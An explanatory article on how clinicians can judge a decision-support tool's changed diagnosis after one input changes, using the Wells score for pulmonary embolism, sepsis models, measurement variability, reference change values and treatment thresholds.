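# How clinicians respond when a small change in patient data changes a decision-support tool's diagnosis

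## When one changed input changes the tool's diagnosis

A clinical decision-support tool is software that takes a patient's data and returns a diagnosis, a risk or a recommendation. The simplest tools add up points for a handful of findings, and the newest are large language models that respond to a typed description of the case. Clinicians constantly revise the data they enter, for example by correcting a typing error, retaking a pulse or changing their mind about a physical sign. Many of these revisions do not change the tool's answer. A flip is a change in the tool's stated diagnosis or risk category after someone has changed one item of the patient's data. The clinician then has two different answers about the same patient, perhaps a minute apart.

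Suppose a patient arrives in an emergency department with sudden breathlessness. The doctor thinks pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs, is the most likely explanation. The monitor shows a heart rate of 102 beats per minute. The doctor enters the findings into a calculator for the Wells score, a widely used points score for embolism, and the result is "embolism likely". A nurse then counts the pulse at 98. The doctor changes that one number, and the result becomes "embolism unlikely".

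### The Wells score and its cut-off

Wells, Anderson and colleagues (2000) built the score from a study of patients with suspected embolism, reported in *Derivation of a Simple Clinical Model to Categorize Patients Probability*. In a random 80% of the patients, they examined 40 clinical variables with logistic regression, which estimates how much each finding raises or lowers the odds of a disease. They kept seven variables, assigned points to each, and tested the score on the remaining 20%.

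| Finding | Points | Patient at 102 beats | Patient at 98 beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical signs of a clot in a deep vein | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternative diagnosis less likely than embolism | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heart rate above 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Immobilisation or surgery in the previous four weeks | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Previous clot in a deep vein or the lungs | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coughing up blood | 1 | 0 | 0 |
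| Cancer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4.5** | **3** |
| **Label (likely if above 4)** | | **likely** | **unlikely** |

A small change in heart rate can change the diagnosis because the score uses two cut-offs, values at which a number moves from one category to another. The first, at 100 beats per minute, determines whether heart rate adds 1.5 points or none. A rise from 98 to 102 therefore adds as much to the total as a rise from 60 to 150, while a rise from 102 to 150 adds nothing. The second, at 4 points, determines which label the total receives. Wells and colleagues chose it aiming for fewer than 2% of patients to have an embolism when the score made it "unlikely" and a D-dimer test, which detects a fragment released by dissolving clots, was negative. The rate was 2.2% in the patients from whom they derived the rule and 1.7% in the patients they had held back. They therefore based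 the cut-off on how much missed disease they would accept in exchange for fewer scans, not on any change in a patient's lungs between 4 and 4.5 points.

Near the cutoff, the wording of the rule can also change the label. MDCalc, an online library of medical calculators, defines "likely" as more than 4 points in its management advice but as 5 or more in its summary of the score, where a total of 4.5 falls into the gap between 4 and 5. Under the original rule, 4.5 is "likely" because it is above 4.

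MDCalc cautions that the score guides the choice of the next test, so neither label is strictly a diagnosis. The flip matters because it changes which test comes next. In the British pathway that Thrombosis UK's *Suspected PE* sets out, a total above 4 leads to an immediate CT scan of the lung arteries, and a total of 4 or less leads to a D-dimer test first. A patient with a heart rate of 102 therefore goes straight to CT, while the same patient at 98 has a blood test first and a scan only if it is positive. MDCalc also reports that in the Christopher study, which followed patients through such a scheme, 37.1% of the "likely" group and 12.1% of the "unlikely" group had an embolism. These are averages for each category, including patients far from the cut-off, so they do not mean that four extra heartbeats a minute triple anyone's risk.

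A doctor using a different rule might not have seen the diagnosis change. Wells and colleagues also published a three-level version, in which "moderate" runs from 2 to 6 points and the patient is "moderate" at both heart rates. Two rules in the review *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* would also give the same result at both heart rates. The revised Geneva score gives 5 points to any heart rate of 95 or more, and the YEARS rule has no heart-rate item. The result does change under the simplified Wells score in *Comparison of VTE risk scores in guidelines for VTE diagnosis*, which gives one point per item and sets "likely" at 2.

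One item in the table, whether another diagnosis is less likely than embolism, is the clinician's own opinion, unlike the rest, and it supplies 3 of this patient's 4.5 points. *Which Is More Valuable in the Diagnosis of Pulmonary Thromboembolism* contrasts the Wells score with the revised Geneva score, which uses only objective criteria. *A comparative analysis of the diagnostic performances of four clinical probability models* cautions that the item may lower agreement between clinicians who score the same patient. That concern may be overstated, since MDCalc cites a validation study of 134 patients that found moderate to substantial agreement. But even if clinicians agree on the item, the heart rate could change this patient's label to "likely" only because the doctor already favoured embolism. Without those 3 points, the patient would score at most 1.5, which is too low for "likely" however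 fast the heart rate.

### From points to language models

A doctor can recalculate a points score on paper and see exactly which item changed. Machine-learning risk models also turn patient data into a number and use a cut-off to assign a label, but their calculations are far too long to check by hand. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe a common example for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Module, part of the Epic hospital record software, computes a risk score from a patient's recorded data and laboratory results, and alerts doctors and nurses when the score passes a threshold. Because the record supplies the data, a new reading can change the label without anybody opening the tool.

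Zhang and colleagues also built a prototype, SepsisLab, whose steps are easier to follow. A neural network takes in the patient's history and then each measurement with its time. Its last layer converts the result into a probability that sepsis will set in within four hours, and the model predicts sepsis if that probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how many cases the designers want to catch and how many false alarms they will tolerate. A heart-rate change of four beats a minute has no fixed effect in such a model, because its effect depends on the patient's other values and on earlier measurements.

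Users may see little of this. Zhang and colleagues interviewed six clinicians about the Epic module, and only one knew that it also lists how much each factor contributed to the score. Another looked at the colour of the score and then followed his own routine. To a user like him, a patient whose score has risen just over the threshold looks the same as one whose score has risen far above it.

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, take in and produce free text. The doctor describes the case and receives one or more possible diagnoses, usually without seeing any points or cut-off. A flip here means that a different diagnosis is listed first. Wording is also an input, so "heart rate 102" and "slightly fast pulse" may produce different answers even when they describe the same patient. The same text can also produce different answers on two occasions, so a changed input may not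 be the cause of a changed answer.

Estimates of how many clinicians use the newer tools for diagnosis depend heavily on what a survey asks. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the headline figure of 81% covers physicians who report any awareness or use of AI in their practice. About 72% used AI for at least one purpose, mostly paperwork and summaries of research, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Elsevier's international survey of 2,757 doctors and nurses, which Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* summarises, found that 49% used AI for work. Of those, 56% frequently or always used general tools such as ChatGPT, and 34% did so with tools made for clinical use.

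Usage logs suggest a faster spread. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research published in October 2026 on OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' medical questions. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of queries. If that share holds across all 270 million queries, clinicians put more than 37 million diagnostic questions to this one platform. The figures don't show how many queries were second attempts with one detail changed.

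### Five reasons for changing an input

In the running case, the doctor replaced 102 with 98. The right response depends almost entirely on why the doctor made the change, but the keystrokes would be the same whatever the reason, and a calculator that keeps only the latest value does not record it.

The 102 may have belonged to the patient in the next bed. If so, the change corrects an error, and the clinician can discard the tool's first diagnosis instead of weighing it against the second, because the first was based on another patient's data.

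A repeat measurement is harder to interpret. If the monitor showed a pulse of 102 and the nurse counted 98 ten minutes later, both readings may be right, because a pulse varies from minute to minute and every measurement has some error. The later reading does not automatically replace the earlier one, so the doctor has to consider both together.

The doctor may instead revise a judgment that is an input to the score. For example, an X-ray shows pneumonia, so the doctor no longer thinks embolism is the likeliest explanation, and the total drops from 4.5 to 1.5. The new label agrees with the doctor because the doctor's revised judgment produced it, so treating the label as further support would count the same evidence twice. The reason for the revision, here the X-ray, deserves scrutiny.

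Rewording matters mainly with language models. If the doctor rephrases the description without changing any facts, the diagnosis should stay the same. If it changes, the tool's diagnosis depends on wording, which gives the doctor reason to trust both answers less.

Finally, the doctor may enter a hypothetical value to see how the tool's output changes. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, call this what-if analysis and cite seven systems that offer it, for screening, clinical diagnosis and the reading of tissue samples. In SepsisLab, the clinician selects a blood test that has not yet been done, such as lactate, and the display shows how its result might shift the predicted risk and narrow the uncertainty around it. This can help the clinician decide whether to order the test. But a hypothetical value adds no information about the patient,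 so it does not justify changing the diagnosis. Sheng and colleagues also caution that bodily measurements are correlated, so a user who raises the blood pressure without changing the heart rate may create a combination that patients seldom show, and the prediction may be inaccurate.

### Flips that the tool displays unasked

In each of these cases the clinician changed the input. Some tools instead search for input changes that would alter the prediction and display them next to it, which is called a counterfactual explanation. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians several such displays for a model that predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The model uses 55 features of the patient, and the study set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of risk. To produce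 each explanation, a program replaced some of the patient's values with values from other patients' records, looking for the fewest replacements that would move the prediction across the cut-off. In one example, the patient would have dropped below it with a lower heart rate, a lower breathing rate, less supplied oxygen and a higher blood pressure. The study also tested attribution explanations, which show how much each input contributed to the prediction rather than which changes would alter it.

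The change of diagnosis shown in a counterfactual explanation differs in two ways from one that a doctor causes by revising a value. First, an algorithm chose the altered values because they were enough to change the output, and nobody had reason to doubt the recorded ones. Second, these explanations rarely alter only one value, and those in this study each altered between three and five features. Experiments with them are therefore only indirect evidence about how a doctor responds after changing one pulse reading. The six clinicians who tried SepsisLab were closer to that situation in one respect, because they chose the hypothetical tests themselves, but Zhang and colleagues collected their opinions of the prototype and did not measure their diagnoses. No published experiment appears to have had clinicians revise one value, see the diagnosis change and then decide what to do.

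The doctor with scores of 4.5 and 3 still has to decide, and some questions come first. Is the fall in heart rate from 102 to 98 a real change in the patient, or could two counts of the same pulse differ by that much? If it is real, how much did the score change, regardless of which side of the cut-off it fell on? Does it make medical sense for such a small difference in heart rate to affect the score this much, or is that a peculiarity of the rule? Only then can the doctor sensibly ask whether to keep the working diagnosis, and with it the scan, or to change it. After that, the doctor has to record what changed and why, and there is the question of who is responsible if the decision proves wrong.

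## Checking whether the change in the input is real

To find out whether the patient's heart rate has really changed, the doctor can start with the quickest checks, confirming that both values belong to this patient, are in the same unit, come from a known time and were copied correctly. The doctor can then repeat the measurement and, if the difference remains, judge whether it is larger than measurement error and normal variation would produce. If an early check fails, the later ones are unnecessary.

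### Patient, unit, time and copying

Unit errors tend to produce large changes, because the two numbers differ by a fixed factor. *Mandatory adherence to diagnostic protocol increases the yield of CTPA* (Walen, de Boer and colleagues, 2016) describes a Dutch hospital where a D-dimer result of 0.5 micrograms per millilitre (500 nanograms per millilitre) or more counts as high. If a doctor types a high result of 0.6 into a box that expects nanograms, the entered value is close to zero, and the tool would advise against a scan for a patient with a low Wells score.

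A correct value can also be recorded with the wrong time. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, a nurse explains that she empties a catheter bag at 11 pm but records it as 9.59 pm, because the software closes the day at 10 pm. This would hardly affect a points score, but a model that uses the time of each measurement, as SepsisLab does, would include the wrong time in its calculation.

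Copying errors are common enough to check for every time. In *Examining clinical decision support integrity*, Gupta and Raja (2014) studied emergency clinicians who had to type the D-dimer result into a decision-support tool when ordering a CT scan for suspected embolism. The researchers compared these entries with the true values held by the laboratory. The entry was accurate for 1,175 of 1,296 patients (90.7%), so about one in eleven was wrong. Ridley, in *Study finds docs aren't 'gaming' decision-support software*, reports that 43 of the 121 errors were made before the laboratory result was available, so these were not copying slips. The researchers suspected that clinicians' data entry may never be more than 90% to 95% accurate, and they recommended filling in such values automatically from the patient's record. This would avoid retyping but would also bring in any errors already in the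 record.

### Heart rates of 102 and 98

Even if both heart rates belong to this patient and nobody mistyped them, a counting error could explain part of the difference. A nurse who counts a pulse for 30 seconds and doubles the result would count 51 beats for a rate of 102 and 49 for a rate of 98. Missing one beat would therefore account for half of the change that moved the patient from "likely" to "unlikely".

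*Exploring the clinical relevance of vital signs statistical calculations* compares 1,025 heart rates that nurses charted with the median of the automatic readings for the hour. On average the two were almost identical, but the limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the differences, ran from 8.5 beats per minute below to 8.6 above. A gap of four beats is well inside that range. However, the doctor is comparing two counts taken ten minutes apart, which might agree more closely than a single charted value and an hour's median.

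The tool's score depends heavily on which reading it receives. In the same data, the hour's highest heart rate was on average 15.4 beats per minute above the nurse's figure and the lowest was 9.9 below it, a spread of about 25 beats. If the software picked the maximum, many patients whose heart rate was usually in the nineties would get the 1.5 points for a fast heart rate.

So the doctor cannot conclude that the pulse has fallen. The two readings average exactly 100, which earns no points because the Wells item requires a pulse above 100, but a result right at the cutoff deserves little trust. More readings would reduce the uncertainty if conditions stay the same. If the patient has had oxygen or a painkiller between readings, the pulse may really have fallen, and the new reading reflects the treatment as well as the illness.

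Breathing rate is harder to measure. *Accuracy and interobserver-agreement of respiratory rate measurements by healthcare professionals* reports how professionals measured the breathing of patients in five videos. Everyone watched the same recordings, so any disagreement was measurement error. About 78% of the measurements were within four breaths a minute of the true rate, but the answers ranged from 6 to 64 breaths a minute. The median answer was generally one to three breaths too high. Clinicians therefore have more reason to recount before believing a changed diagnosis if their tool has a cut-off for breathing rate than if it relies on heart rate.

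### The reference change value

Laboratories have a standard way to decide whether two results from the same person differ by more than chance. It starts from the coefficient of variation, or CV, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. The analytical CV describes how much results scatter when a laboratory measures the same sample repeatedly. The within-person CV describes how much a person's level moves around its usual value while their health stays the same. The reference change value combines them:

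reference change value = 1.96 × √2 × √(analytical CV² + within-person CV²)

The last part of the formula is the total scatter of a single result. Because both results have that scatter, the difference between them scatters √2 times as widely. The formula includes 1.96 because, if nothing has changed in the patient, 95% of differences should fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. A difference larger than the reference change value would therefore arise by chance less than one time in twenty.

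HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous eight to twelve weeks, is a good example because the diagnosis of diabetes depends on a cut-off of 6.5%. Suppose a patient's first result is 6.6% and the second is 6.4%. Assume for now an analytical CV of 3% and a within-person CV of 2%. The total scatter is then √(9 + 4), or 3.6%, and the reference change value is 10.0%. The fall of 0.2 points is only 3.0% of the first result. For the fall to exceed the reference change value, the second result would have to be about 5.9% or lower.

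Published figures lead to the same conclusion. *Impact of analytical and biological variations on classification of diabetes* gives an analytical CV of 3.5% for HbA1c, notes that some laboratory methods can achieve 2%, and takes a within-person CV of 1.8% from a database of biological variation studies. Ricós, Fernández-Calle and colleagues (2020) later put the within-person figure at 1.2% in *Critical appraisal and meta-analysis of biological variation studies*. The table uses both and adds glucose for comparison.

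| Test | Analytical CV | Within-person CV | Reference change value |
|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c, assumed figures | 3.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| HbA1c, typical laboratory | 3.5% | 1.8% | 10.9% |
| HbA1c, more precise method | 2.0% | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| HbA1c, more precise method, 2020 within-person figure | 2.0% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Fasting glucose | 2.5% | 5.7% | 17.3% |
| Glucose after a test drink of sugar | 2.5% | 16.7% | 46.8% |

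Better laboratories help only up to a point. Even with no measurement error, the reference change value for HbA1c would be 3.3%, using the lower estimate of within-person variation, so the fall from 6.6% to 6.4% would still be too small to show a real change. Glucose is less stable, and the result after a sugar drink would have to change by almost half before a doctor could be confident that the patient had changed.

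The within-person figures are less certain than the table suggests. Ricós and colleagues pooled studies of healthy people, gave six of the nine newly found studies the lowest quality grade they awarded, and reported a range of 0.3% to 2.5% around the 1.2% for HbA1c. *Within-individual variation of HbA1c measurements in primary care* (Gough, Marshall and Sitch, 2025) cautions that such estimates come from limited data that often do not apply to ordinary practice. The fall of 0.2 points is still too small to distinguish from normal variation, because with an analytical CV of 2%, even a within-person CV of 0.3% gives a reference change value of 5.6%.

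*Exercise on Prescription* provides a more direct check. It measured HbA1c three times within a week in nine people. Little real change was likely in that time, because HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over two or three months. The standard deviation within each person was 0.13 points in blood from a vein and 0.16 in blood from a finger prick. By the same formula, two results would have to differ by about 0.36 points for vein blood, or 0.44 for finger-prick blood, to suggest a real change. Nine people are too few to settle the exact figure, but the results are broadly consistent with the earlier calculation.

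This assumes that the same laboratory handled both samples. *Impact of analytical and biological variations on classification of diabetes* also lists systematic differences between laboratories, from 3% too low to 2.5% too high for HbA1c. Sending the second sample to a different laboratory could therefore produce the whole fall from 6.6% to 6.4%.

When two results differ by less than the reference change value, the patient's level may still have changed, but these results can't establish that it did. The doctor also can't tell from the difference which result to believe. If both are estimates of the same underlying level, the best guess is their average, 6.5%, which is exactly at the cut-off and counts as diabetes. This is partly why the World Health Organization requires two results at or above the cut-off to diagnose diabetes in a person without symptoms. When the two results fall on opposite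 sides of the cut-off, taking a third sample is more useful than debating the first two.

### How large a change general practitioners treat as real

Clinicians rarely calculate a reference change value in routine practice. In *Postanalytical external quality assessment of blood glucose and hemoglobin A₁c*, Skeie, Perich and colleagues (2005) sent questionnaires to general practitioners in seven countries to find out what they use instead, and received 2,538 responses. One case concerned a finger-prick glucose result that might lead to a diagnosis of diabetes, and the other an HbA1c result in a patient already being treated for type 2 diabetes. The doctors stated how much a second result would have to differ from the first for them to consider the change clinically significant.

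The researchers then used the formula in reverse to calculate how precise a laboratory would have to be for the change a doctor treated as real to be trustworthy. For example, suppose a doctor treats a 15% change in glucose as real (the 15% is invented). With the within-person CV of 5.7% from the table, a stable patient's own variation gives a reference change value of 15.8% before the laboratory adds any error, so even a perfectly precise laboratory could not show with 95% confidence that a 15% change was real. At 80% confidence, where 1.28 replaces 1.96, an analytical CV of up to 6% would be good enough, and laboratories are much more precise than that.

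For glucose, laboratories could achieve the precision implied by the doctors' median answer at 80% confidence, but not at the conventional 95%. The typical doctor was therefore willing to treat a change as real even if it would occur by chance more than one time in twenty, though no more than about one time in five. Eighty per cent confidence seems enough to justify repeating a test, but not telling a patient that they no longer have diabetes. The fall from 6.6% to 6.4%, a relative change of about 3%, would not meet even the 80% standard, which requires a change of at least 4.2% using the most favourable published figures in the table.

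For HbA1c, the doctors accepted a smaller change as real when the result went up than when it went down. Random variation gives little reason to treat rises and falls differently. More likely, doctors confuse whether a result has changed with how bad it would be to miss a change, and missing a deterioration seems worse than missing an improvement. Answers followed a similar pattern in all seven countries but varied considerably between doctors within each country, so two doctors may well disagree about whether the same two results show a real change.

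The surveyed doctors answered questions about pairs of numbers, without seeing a decision-support tool or a changed diagnosis. A changed diagnosis might make a small difference look more important than it would on its own, but the survey did not test this.

### Judgments and patients' own reports

The reference change value can't be calculated for a clinician's opinion, because it requires a measured scatter and an opinion has none. For the Wells item on whether another diagnosis is less likely than pulmonary embolism, the closest substitute for scatter is how often two clinicians give the same answer for the same patient. MDCalc reports moderate to substantial agreement, but the tool's result can still change because a different doctor answered the item, even when the patient, the measurements and the tool are unchanged.

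Such a judgment is hard to recover from a chart. When two researchers reviewed patient records for *Automated Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment Using the Wells Criteria*, they gave the three points for the doctor's opinion in every case. This makes scoring consistent, but it replaces the uncertainty about that opinion with a fixed assumption, so every patient with a pulse above 100 is rated "likely".

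Dropping the opinion item may make the score less accurate. *Which Is More Valuable in the Diagnosis of Pulmonary Thromboembolism* found higher sensitivity and specificity for the Wells score than for more objective scores, despite the variation between clinicians. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* suggests that a score with such an item may be widely used because embolism is difficult to diagnose. If a doctor's changed opinion caused the flip, a sensible check is to ask a colleague to score the item without seeing either label.

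Patients' answers about themselves also vary when the questions are repeated. *Exercise on Prescription* tested the repeat agreement of questionnaires on health and physical activity. For the SF-12, a 12-question general health questionnaire, agreement averaged 90%, so about one answer in ten changed. The average kappa was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa can be this low despite 90% agreement because chance alone produces high agreement when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If a patient first denies a recent operation and then remembers it, that is a new fact worth confirming in the records, whereas a change from "good" to "fair" health may only be a different choice of word.

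### Values entered to obtain a particular answer

The errors described so far were innocent, but a clinician who wants a scan can also enter whatever value will let the order through. In the study by Gupta and Raja, the tool advised against a CT scan when the Wells score was low and the clinician entered a normal D-dimer. Of the 121 wrong entries, 55 (4.2% of all orders) avoided an alert. In 15 of these, the clinician reported a raised D-dimer although the laboratory had already reported a normal one. In the other 40, the clinician stated that nobody had ordered the test, although a normal result existed. Clinicians later cancelled 21 of the 55 scans, and the other 34 showed no embolism.

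The researchers did not investigate motives, so 4.2% is closer to an upper limit on deliberate D-dimer falsification than an estimate of it. A doctor may not have known that a colleague had ordered the test. The editorial *Justification* similarly notes that mismatches between a tool and the record can also come from errors in the record or from a complicated case. The figure may be too low as a measure of falsification overall, because it covers only the one item that a laboratory could check. A clinician who wanted a scan could instead have given the three points for opinion, which a comparison of D-dimer values would not have revealed.

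Tajmir, Raja and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries*, looked for manipulation in a randomised trial. Their tool applied the Ottawa Ankle Rules, which determine who needs an X-ray from findings such as tenderness over particular bones. An investigator compared the entries with the physicians' notes in 158 sampled charts from the group with the tool. The entries conflicted with the notes in 1.3% of charts and agreed in 10.7%. In the rest, the notes were too incomplete to compare. This left about 19 comparable charts, two of them with conflicts, which is far too few to say whether manipulation was rare.

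In the trial's main results, clinicians with the tool had much higher recorded adherence to the ankle rule than those without it (92.6% against 61.8%), but they also X-rayed more ankles (64.3% against 48.9%). Exaggerated tenderness would produce both results, but so would worse injuries among their patients. Clinically significant fractures were about twice as common in the group with the tool, which Tajmir and colleagues took as a sign that randomisation may have failed to balance the groups.

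Walen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a hospital began requiring a Wells score on electronic scan requests. Physicians appeared to raise their scores over time, even though a scan required no minimum score. More requests looked appropriate, but the share of scans that found an embolism did not increase, as it should have if the scores had risen because doctors were choosing patients better.

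Walen and colleagues asked for the score on a paper form in their own hospital and saw no such inflation. The share of positive scans rose from 23.0% to 29.6%, although the increase was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for patients' age, heart history and place of referral. Doctors could have changed the label for many patients by misreporting a single 1.5-point item, since the median Wells total was 4 and the middle half of patients scored between 3 and 4.5. But they had little reason to misreport a pulse, because the hospital refused no scans and about half of the scanned patients had a score in the lower category.

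Interviews also suggest that users invent data mainly when a tool stops them from continuing their work. Richardson, Dauber-Decker and colleagues (2021), in *Barriers to the Use of Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 12 emergency clinicians about a Wells-based tool that they could dismiss at any time. The clinicians gave many reasons for ignoring it, including lack of time and fear of missing an embolism, and one said he did the scoring in his head. The researchers did not identify false entry as a barrier, though clinicians may be reluctant to admit it to an interviewer. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, a physician described a pop-up that blocked his prescription until he entered new data, and said "you are just going to make it up". *Association between radiological CDSS availability and quality of imaging referrals* warns that requiring users to enter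 structured data frustrates them without solving the problem of manipulation.

None of these studies followed a clinician who saw one answer and then went back to change an input. They compared final entries with a chart or a laboratory result, or looked at trends across many patients. An audit log could show whether a change followed an answer, but not why the clinician made it. An honest correction is based on evidence, such as a nurse's count or a laboratory report, that would justify the new value whichever label it produced, and not on the label itself.

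Selective checking falls between the two, and a well-meaning doctor can do it without noticing. Suppose the patient's pulse is hovering around 100, so each reading is equally likely to be above or below it. A doctor who dislikes the label "likely" and takes up to three readings, stopping at the first one below 100, has a seven in eight chance of getting one. Every reading is genuine, but the procedure favors the answer the doctor prefers. To avoid this, the doctor should decide how many readings to take before seeing the label, and then use all of them. If the unwelcome label prompted the recount, the doctor should also recheck the inputs that supported the preferred label.

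## Judging how much the tool's answer has moved

Once the doctor has decided which input to trust, the size of the change in the tool's probability matters more than a change of label, because the label can change when the probability has barely moved and stay the same when it has almost halved.

### From 52% to 48%

SepsisLab lets clinicians try out blood tests hypothetically. One of these tests measures lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The odds of sepsis are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that the patient does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% therefore means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Suppose a logistic model, far simpler than SepsisLab's, adds 0.8 to the log-odds of sepsis for each extra millimole of lactate per litre, and this patient's other findings contribute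 −1.6 (both figures are invented).

log-odds = −1.6 + 0.8 × lactate

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

A lactate of 2.1 gives log-odds of 0.08 and a probability of 52%. If a second sample gives 1.9, the log-odds fall to −0.08 and the probability to 48%. With a cut-off at 50%, the label changes from "sepsis" to "no sepsis", although the chance of sepsis is about even both times. The fall in lactate may not exceed the reference change value.

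A second patient whose probability drops from 80% to 20% gets the same change of label, but this drop gives the doctor far more reason to reconsider. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to −1.39, and a change in lactate alone would have to be a fall of about 3.5 millimoles per litre to cause this.

The effect on the probability also depends on the starting point. In this model, a fall of 0.2 in lactate always lowers the log-odds by 0.16. Near 50%, that lowers the probability by four percentage points, but if lactate falls from 6.0 to 5.8, the probability only drops from 96.1% to 95.4%. If the designers had set the cut-off at 10%, the same fall in lactate could change a patient's label by lowering the probability from 10.7% to 9.3%.

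### What the Wells groups imply for one patient

The Wells score gives points, not a probability, so the doctor has to look up how often people with a similar score turned out to have an embolism. The Christopher study, which van Belle, Büller and colleagues published in 2006 as *Effectiveness of managing suspected pulmonary embolism using an algorithm*, followed 3,306 patients in 12 Dutch centres. It found an embolism in 37.1% of patients whose score made one "likely" and 12.1% of those whose score made one "unlikely".

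Narrower bands of scores give a closer estimate of this patient's risk than those two averages. Lucassen, Douma and colleagues (2010), in *Excluding pulmonary embolism in primary care using the Wells-rule*, reanalysed data from the same study's 2,701 outpatients and counted the embolisms below several cut-offs. Subtracting each count from the next gives the frequency in each band.

| Wells total | Patients | With embolism | Frequency |
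|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 559 | 24 | 4.3% |
| 1 to 2 | 360 | 34 | 9.4% |
| 2.5 or 3 | 853 | 143 | 16.8% |
| 3.5 or 4 | 104 | 25 | 24.0% |
| **All "unlikely" (4 or less)** | **1,876** | **226** | **12.0%** |
| **All "likely" (above 4)** | **825** | **about 320** | **about 39%** |

With a pulse of 98, the patient scores 3 points, which falls in a band where about 17% had an embolism. The average for the whole "unlikely" group is lower because it includes hundreds of people who scored zero. With a pulse of 102, the patient scores 4.5 points, the lowest total in the "likely" group, where totals can reach 12.5. The frequency at 4.5 is therefore probably between the 24% just below the cut-off and the 39% for everyone above it. These figures are rough. The 24%, for instance, comes from only 104 people, and the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 33%.

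Even the frequency of embolism among patients with exactly the same score is not this patient's probability, because patients can reach that score in different ways. A score of 3 can come from the doctor's opinion alone or from a fast pulse and a recent operation together. The patients who got 1.5 points for heart rate include some with a pulse of 140, and embolisms among them raise the frequency that the doctor would use for someone with a pulse of 102.

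How much the answer appears to move also depends on which table the doctor uses. *An Analysis of Patients That Underwent Computed Tomography Pulmonary Angiography* gives average probabilities for the three-level version of the score: 3.6% for low, 20.5% for moderate and 66.7% for high. A doctor using that table would put the patient at 20.5% both before and after the recount.

The frequency of embolism in each group also differs between hospitals. *The use of clinical decision rules for pulmonary embolism* covers 353 emergency patients who had a CT scan. Embolism was almost equally common in the "unlikely" group (18.5%) and the "likely" group (19.0%), so in that hospital a change from one group to the other would have barely helped the doctor predict the scan result. These patients are not typical of everyone with suspected embolism, because all of them had a scan.

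*Assessment of the Utilization of Validated Diagnostic Predictive Tools and D-Dimer* provides the closest evidence on patients who could receive either label. Two reviewers scored the same patients separately. Embolism was present in 10.1% of the patients both reviewers labelled "unlikely" and 29.4% of those both labelled "likely". The reviewers disagreed about 212 patients, roughly a quarter, and 16% of these had an embolism. In the running case, the label changes with the pulse count rather than the reviewer, but it seems reasonable to regard that patient as having an intermediate risk too, whichever label the tool shows.

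### The probability at which the decision changes

How much a change in probability matters depends on what the doctor would do differently. Two American physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, worked out a way to answer this, which *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* dates to 1975. They looked for the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating, now known as the treatment threshold. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the calculation. It uses four utilities, numbers that express how good or bad each outcome is: U1 for a treated patient who has the disease, U2 for a treated patient who doesn't, U3 for an untreated patient who has it and U4 for an untreated patient who doesn't. If p is the probability of disease, then:

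expected utility of treating = p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

expected utility of not treating = p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

At the threshold the two are equal. Let B stand for U1 − U3, the benefit of treatment to someone who has the disease, and H for U4 − U2, the harm of treatment to someone who doesn't. Setting the two lines equal and solving for p gives:

treatment threshold = H / (H + B)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. It is 50% only when the benefit and harm are equal. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria and lung cancer as examples of low and high thresholds. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

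The next table applies a tool's cut-off of 50% and a treatment threshold of 10% to four changes in probability.

| Probability before and after | Odds divided by | Label (cut-off 50%) | Decision (threshold 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% to 48% | 1.2 | changes | treat both times |
| 80% to 20% | 16 | changes | treat both times |
| 95% to 55% | 16 | same | treat both times |
| 12% to 8% | 1.6 | same | changes from treating to not treating |

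Only the last change affects whether the doctor should treat the patient, even though it would not flip the tool's diagnosis. The fall from 80% to 20% should make the doctor look harder for another diagnosis, but a 20% chance of the disease is still enough to justify this treatment.

The treatment threshold can move as well. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that withholding treatment does more harm to a severely ill patient than to a mildly ill one, and that clinicians and informed patients weigh the risks and benefits differently. A revised input showing that the patient is sicker, such as a much lower blood pressure, may both raise the probability of disease and lower the threshold.

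In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer described a second threshold, which *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains. Below the test threshold, the disease is so improbable that the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the treatment threshold, the doctor can treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test. In the running case, the British pathway calls for a test at both 3 and 4.5 points, so the new pulse count affects only whether a D-dimer test comes before the scan.

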